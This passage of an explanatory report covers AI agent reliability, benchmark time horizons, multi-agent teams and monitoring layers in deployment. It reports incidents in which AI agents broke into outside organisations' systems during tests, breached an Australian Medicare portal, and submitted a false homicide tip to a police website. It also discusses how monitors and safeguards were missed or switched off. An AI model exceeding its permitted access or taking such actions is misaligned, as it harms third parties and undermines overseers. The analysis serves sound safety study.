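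Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Newer models judged their own chances of success better on average and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models coped well with failing tools, but many still did worse when someone reworded a request. Consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across runs, but in a different order.

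The consistency measure gives the steady system a score of 1 and the erratic one a score of 0, but it also gives a score of 1 to a system that fails every task every time. A model that improves from 10% to 90% on every task has a consistency of 0.64 both before and after, although its chance of five successes in a row rises from 0.001% to 59%. Rabanser and colleagues chose such measures to keep reliability separate from accuracy. A flat score therefore means that the remaining failures are about as hard to anticipate as before, though users may still get more dependable work than they did two years ago. Robustness also had little room to rise, since several models were already close to the maximum on two of its three measures.

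Errors in a test can make agents look less reliable than they are. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues left those out. With the faulty tasks included, the agents looked less predictable, because an agent that was confident and correct could still be marked wrong when the answer key was wrong. The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each. The choice of harness may well affect reliability more than it affects accuracy, but these results can't show whether it does.

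### Whether larger models fail more consistently

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model can approach a task in more ways and so varies more between runs. Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divide a model's error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. For example, suppose a shop needs 100 chairs. One purchasing agent always orders 110, and another orders 90 or 110 at random. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance its incoherence, which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

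In all the tasks and leading models they measured, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and they conclude that scale alone seems unlikely to remove incoherence. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that larger models carried out longer tasks but remained vulnerable to their own mistakes.

Incoherence, however, is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model gets better. Suppose an old model has a squared error of 80 from bias and 20 from variance, and a new one has 10 from each. Incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, although the new model has half the variance and a fifth of the total error. Greater incoherence can even be convenient for whoever runs the system, because averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. But it can also make problems harder to find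 in testing. An agent that always orders 110 chairs will probably reveal the problem in its first test, while an agent that makes a different rare mistake each time may pass hundreds of tests before it does something expensive.

### Time horizons at 80% and 99%

Time horizons are usually given for 50% success, the threshold that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. On METR's S-curve, the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon multiplied by (1/4)^(1/b), where b is again the steepness of the curve. When b is lower, success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, so the two horizons are further apart. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of nearly seven hours if b is 1, but under three hours if b is 0.6.

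The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. METR's response to this kind of objection is that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. METR and Marcus can both be right, because the 99% horizon could grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon and still be far shorter. The model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of 16 minutes if b is 1, or 46 seconds if b is 0.6.

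This sensitivity is one reason METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would also require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. To be 95% sure that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on some kind of task, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row, or about 3,000 for 99.9%. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which no one could verify by running an agent on tasks and counting failures.

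Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to code interpreters, checks and harnesses rather than to larger models. Checkers can help a system complete longer jobs, as the arithmetic shows. But when researchers kept the model fixed and swapped one mature harness for another, success rates often hardly changed, so he probably gives too little credit to improvements in the models.

### Benchmark tasks and work inside the companies

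METR warns against reading its time horizons as a measure of what AI can do on the job, since agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. Developers can also train models by reinforcement learning on any task that a program can grade, so models may be unusually well prepared for tests like METR's.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finished, without further human help, real tasks that OpenAI's researchers had delegated to them. The middle columns below show the success rates as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The last two columns come from drawing METR's S-curve through each pair of rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

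| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months while the 80% horizon barely changed, which would depart from METR's parallel trends. But the 80% figures are uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegated. The table understates progress if they began giving agents messier work as the models improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid hopeless requests.

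Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code to run finished models.

Naam's case against benchmark extrapolations rests on these figures and on some that Google published in a model card for Gemini 4. Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. This implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps at 80% success are fairer comparisons because they are for the same models inside and outside the companies. Naam adds that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

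Naam lists three objections to the argument: ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could explain a good deal. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of six hours and an 80% horizon of 90 minutes on tasks it has some chance of completing, but 15% of the tasks people delegate are impossible at any length, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea is wrong. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the model must succeed on 94% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon drops to about 22 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls only to 4.2 hours. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would have no 80% horizon.

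Consistent with this, the gap is smaller at 50%. METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours that OpenAI's October figures imply, much less than 33 times. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the estimates are based on different people's time. METR describes its two-hour tasks as what a newcomer could do in two hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, and a newcomer would take three times as long, the internal horizon of 2.2 hours becomes 6.6 hours when measured in a newcomer's time, as METR does.

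The objection about Anthropic is hard to assess because the company redacted parts of METR's October report. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, so the figure cannot be converted into a success rate. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's ratings.

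Naam is therefore right that nobody should plan as if an agent could work alone for as long as its benchmark horizon. The figures are weaker evidence that the models lack the ability, because they also include failures caused by the request or the working environment. An agent that succeeds well under 80% of the time can also be valuable if someone checks its work. The Rundown AI reports that in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents.

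### Adding more agents

A company can also divide a long job among several agents. They can work in parallel and check one another, but each handover is another step that can fail. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the software combines their results. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents exchange messages as equals. A hybrid team has both a lead agent and direct exchanges between the other agents. The study tested 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark, and kept the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same.

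Teams of agents helped most when the work divided easily. On financial analysis, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, in relative terms. On web research, decentralised teams scored 9.2% higher. On a planning game, where each move depends on the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

Adding agents tended to lower the score once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a benchmark's tasks. A good single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to correct, but the team still has to spend effort on coordination. With a fixed token budget, each member of a team has fewer tokens to work with and must use some of them on messages, which leave out part of what the sender knows. The 45% threshold probably depends on that fixed budget. A company that gives every agent a full budget pays more but removes one of the main disadvantages of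 using a team.

Errors spread most in teams without a central check. They multiplied 17.2-fold in the step-by-step record of independent teams, compared with 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures refer to mistakes along the way, not failed tasks, since even a 10% failure rate could not rise 17-fold without exceeding 100%. By this measure, the lead agent prevented about three-quarters of the additional mistakes, which is useful but well short of the nine in ten errors that the checker repaired in the 100-step example.

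Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict a system's score from the model's capability, the type of task and measures of coordination. It accounted for 37% of the variation on data left out of the fit, or 41% with a capability measure based on the tasks themselves. At 37%, the formula's typical error is only about a fifth smaller than the error from always predicting the average score. By comparison, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the best model size in Porian and colleagues' corrected experiments on pretraining.

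The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent formula, because a close fit is much easier to get in pretraining. Pretraining researchers vary compute over several orders of magnitude within one recipe and measure a loss averaged over a huge number of tokens, whereas Kim and colleagues had to cover six dissimilar benchmarks whose tasks mostly end in success or failure. A close fit also doesn't guarantee good advice, as the faulty scaling law of 2020 showed. Even so, nobody can yet forecast the success rate of a team of agents nearly as accurately as developers can forecast the loss of a large training run from small ones.

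The formula was better at ranking the arrangements, and picked the best one in 87% of held-out cases. How useful this is depends on how often a designer would be right by always choosing the same arrangement. Average scores rose with the models' general capability under all five arrangements, so using a better model improved scores more dependably than adding agents.

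## Monitoring and working procedures in deployed systems

Testing cannot reveal every failure before release, so the harm from the remaining failures depends on how the people and software around the model respond. They have to notice each failure, stop it, trace its cause, undo the damage and prevent a repeat. A better model fails less often, but each remaining failure still needs all of this work.

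### The layers of a deployment

Suppose the online shop now lets an agent handle refunds. A careful deployment would have several layers around it:

| Layer | What it does in the shop | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Record each request, what the model saw and what it did | Anything, until somebody searches them |
| Automatic checks | Block a refund larger than the price paid | Faults that nobody wrote a check for |
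| Permissions | Hold refunds above $50 for a person to approve | Many small wrong refunds |
| Staged release | Gives a new version to 1% of customers first | Rare faults |
| Human review | Staff read a sample of conversations | Faults outside the sample, or ones the reader overlooks |
| Incident reports | Record what went wrong and what will change | Faults that nobody noticed |

Most of the other work depends on logs. If the agent has been refunding too little, the shop can return to the old version in minutes, but it needs the logs to find out which customers to repay and how much each is owed. A useful incident report then leads to a change in another layer, such as an automatic check for the fault that got through.

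Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes monitoring both while an agent works and afterwards. One program checks for models unexpectedly getting internet access or probing the limits of their test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Other programs search the records of past evaluations. The live check can prevent harm but has to work quickly and look for specific things, while later searches can be much broader but happen after the action.

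A search of the logs can also miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found that set in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering material to share with METR, an outside organisation.

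### How detection time changes the harm

For a fault that keeps recurring, the total harm is roughly:

Harm = faults per day × days until someone stops them × harm per fault

Say the shop's agent handles 10,000 requests a day and wrongly refuses a refund in 0.2% of them, or 20 a day. If nobody notices for 60 days, 1,200 customers lose money. A model with half the error rate would reduce that to 600, while keeping the old model and noticing the problem after two days would reduce it to 40.

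The two factors aren't independent, because rarer faults take longer to find. Suppose an employee reads 100 randomly chosen conversations a day and recognises every fault. At an error rate of 0.2%, the first bad refusal turns up after five days on average, by which time there have been 100. At 0.1%, it takes ten days at ten a day, which is again 100. In general:

Expected faults before discovery = V/(n × q)

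When random sampling is the only way to find a persistent fault, the expected number of people affected before discovery is V/(nq), where V is the number of requests a day, n is the number the employee reads, and q is the chance of recognising a fault when reading one. The formula doesn't include the error rate, so a better model delays the harm without reducing the number of people affected. If business grows tenfold and the shop still has one reader, that number rises from 100 to 1,000.

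Real shops also get complaints from customers about refusals, but rarely about refunds that are too generous, so errors in the customer's favour can last much longer.

Staged release reduces the first factor in the harm formula. With 1% of customers on the new version, a bad refusal occurs once every five days on average, instead of 20 times a day. But there is a 37% chance that none occurs in the first five days, and the shop might then release the fault to everyone.

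### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

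The tip did little damage because the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Once the police knew about the tip, they found it in the site's records. The spam filter and the records were ordinary tools that had nothing to do with the model. Stopping the tip was partly luck, because a more convincing one might have passed the filter. A stricter filter would discard more real tips.

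On its side of the system, Anthropic noticed the fault late and had nothing in place to stop it. A rule that let the agent fill in forms on live sites but not submit them would have been enough. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action and describes the impact of the known cases as minimal. To prevent more of them, the company changed its training. It also cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Cutting off access works whatever the model does, but it makes the evaluations less like real use.

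### Eighty-eight days in the Medicare case

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agency Services Australia runs the portal. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

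| Interval | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | By 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to somebody reading it | 11 September | 1 |
| From reading it to confirming the weakness | 15 September | 4 |

OpenAI found the breach by looking back through what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which makes the 54 days this took easier to understand. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because the company already had the incident on record. It then emailed an inbox for public tips, which the agency checked once a day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the prime minister's complaint about the company's delay. The dates support him, since OpenAI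 accounted for 83 days and faster work in Canberra could have saved five at most.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept its access, so the known harm did not grow during those weeks. The danger still grew, because anyone else who found the portal's weakness could exploit it. A better-behaved model might never have broken in, but after 19 June no improvement to the model could have shortened the delay.

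### Which version of the chatbot?

In the third case, people disagree about whether a safeguard was running at all. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI platforms before the US midterm elections. The test covered 151,872 answers about 63 closely fought races and found large differences in accuracy between platforms, as well as gaps between English and Spanish. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reports that 14% of answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated, with rates of one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT.

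Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface, which other companies use to build Claude into their own products. The testers answered that they had seen comparable results on the website.

In 2024, Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reported that Anthropic's election safeguards would reach its chatbot before its developer interface. Google's and Meta's chatbots avoided errors that their models made when accessed through developer interfaces.

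But the explanation probably doesn't account for most of the errors in 2026. Web search for current information is an important safeguard. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that two Claude models ran a search on 92% and 95% of more than 600 test prompts about the midterms. If Claude had searched that often in the independent test, and every answer without a search had been wrong, missing searches would explain only 5 to 8 wrong answers in 100. Either the search was off far more often, or many answers were wrong even after a search. Anthropic's figures can't show which, since they count searches and not correct answers. Running the same questions through both routes on the same day, and logging each search, would distinguish the two explanations.

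Gardner's report appeared eight days before the election, which left some time to fix the answers but hardly any to reach voters who had already read a wrong one. A correct answer doesn't help a voter who has already missed the registration deadline.

### What happens to software teams

The best-known evidence on working procedures comes from DORA, a Google research programme that has surveyed software teams for years. Nearly all respondents in its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) used AI at work. The report describes AI as an amplifier of the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems of badly run ones. The largest returns came from a good internal platform, clear workflows and teams with shared goals.

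Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the main result as higher throughput, often with reduced stability. Teams released more work, and more of it needed fixing afterwards. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was unsurprising because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. If that explanation is right, the instability should fade as teams adapt. The survey can't test this because it records what people say about their teams at a single point in time. Its correlations may also partly reflect the kind of organisation that adopts AI well.

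The figures for 2026 look worse, but they are second-hand. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about a later DORA report, says that incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. These can't both describe the same teams over the same period unless the number of pull requests fell by about half, and the post says that output rose. The post also gives a more believable figure from DORA's model, in which the share of changes that cause a failure rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI.

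Even that small rise matters when the number of changes also grows. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, which summarises data from CircleCI, a seller of software for testing and releasing code, reports that average throughput rose 59% in a year, almost entirely because of the top 5% of teams. If a team goes from 1,000 changes a month to 1,590 and its failure rate goes from 5% to 6%, its monthly failures rise from 50 to about 95. The people who repair them then have almost twice as many to handle.

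### Can people keep up?

People review worse when they hurry. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) analysed 2,500 reviews at Cisco. In 87% of the reviews done faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average. Some of the fast reviews may have covered simple code, and Cohen's company sold reviewing software, but a limit near that speed is plausible. At 400 lines an hour for four hours a day, one person can review 1,600 lines a day. An agent that writes 10,000 lines a day would need more than six such reviewers.

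Better output can make review worse as well. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged job applications less accurately than those with the worse one, because they spent less time on each application and followed the recommendation more often. People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Neither experiment involved reading long reports or code, so the effects may differ in size for those tasks.

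If reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, a better model could lose part of its advantage at the review stage. Suppose an old model gets half of its answers wrong and reviewers miss 7% of the errors, so 35 in 1,000 answers are wrong and undetected. A new model gets 1% wrong and reviewers miss 30% of those errors, which leaves 3 in 1,000. The new model makes 50 times fewer errors, but only about 12 times fewer get past review. Airports counter this effect by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check. A company can likewise plant known errors among an agent's outputs, which keeps reviewers alert and measures how many they catch.

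People cannot read every transcript from the largest deployments. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but four known cases are a small test, and Claude may overlook the same things that led another Claude model to act wrongly.

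Human review can't keep pace with AI output if people have to read all of it. It can keep up for longer if people's approval is required only for irreversible actions, and people otherwise examine what automatic checks flag and read random samples to find what the checks miss. Their workload then depends on the number of risky actions, which a company can limit. Estimating the error rate from samples also still takes little work, because the sample size needed for a given precision hardly depends on total volume. But to hold down the number of errors as volume grows, the sample or the automatic checks have to grow too.

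### Do more layers make a safer system?

The hope that a system can be reliable even when its parts make mistakes comes largely from aviation. In *Human error: models and management* (2000), the psychologist James Reason compared defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only when the holes line up. Pilots, instruments, air traffic controllers and mechanics all make mistakes, yet airliners rarely crash, because other layers of defence usually stop a mistake before it causes an accident.

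Adding layers greatly reduces the calculated share of missed faults, but the calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. The table starts with layers that each miss 10% of faults, then adds a 1% chance that a common cause disables all of them.

| Layers | Faults missed, independent layers | Faults missed, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
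| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

After the second layer, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause, so a fifth or tenth layer would barely reduce it.

In 1983, an Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil from all three engines on one flight because mechanics had fitted the same part to each engine without its seals. The crew restarted one engine and landed. Having three engines gave little protection against a mistake repeated on all of them, so airlines now try to avoid having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines of a twin-engined aircraft.

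The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a similar failure in AI. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access. A single setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, which might otherwise have shown within days that the filters were blocking nothing.

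Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. The danger is greatest when parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can easily see (interactive complexity) and when events follow one another too quickly for anyone to step in (tight coupling). Safety devices add more parts, and so more interactions. In the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, a light showed that the control system had signaled a valve to close. The operators thought the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water.

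Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a matter of control: whoever controls a process needs an accurate picture of its state, and accidents happen when that picture is wrong, even if every component works as specified. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents fit this account well. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, and the models ran without the safeguards of released versions, as is standard in such tests. Both choices were reasonable as long as the simulation was sealed, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. An automatic test of the connection before each run would have exposed the false assumption, whereas an extra check on Claude's answers would have left it in place.

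Perrow thought society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, because their accidents were unavoidable and too harmful, whereas Leveson thinks designers can prevent such accidents by working out which conditions must always hold and enforcing them. The AI cases above favour Leveson so far, since each had a fairly simple remedy. But people identified the remedies after the failures, and Perrow's point is that they couldn't have listed all the dangerous combinations in advance.

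The number of possible interactions to monitor grows faster than the number of agents. Five agents that can all exchange messages have 10 possible pairings, and 20 agents have 190. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) applies research on human organisations to this problem. As a firm grows, specialisation makes it more efficient, but monitoring and coordination cost more, and it can't simply duplicate its good managers. The comparison with firms is an analogy rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a company doesn't gain skilled supervision just by buying more computing.

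Layers of checks work best when they fail for different reasons, when there is time to react and when people can reverse mistakes. Much software development meets these conditions. A test and a colleague examine the same change in different ways, and the team can restore yesterday's version if both miss something. Perrow's warning applies more to an agent that acts on other people's systems, where a submitted form or a payment takes effect at once. It also applies when the agent, its automatic reviewer and the program that summarises its work for a person all run on the same model. Another layer of the same kind adds little in these cases. A company would gain more from a different kind of check, or from making the agent wait before it does anything irreversible.
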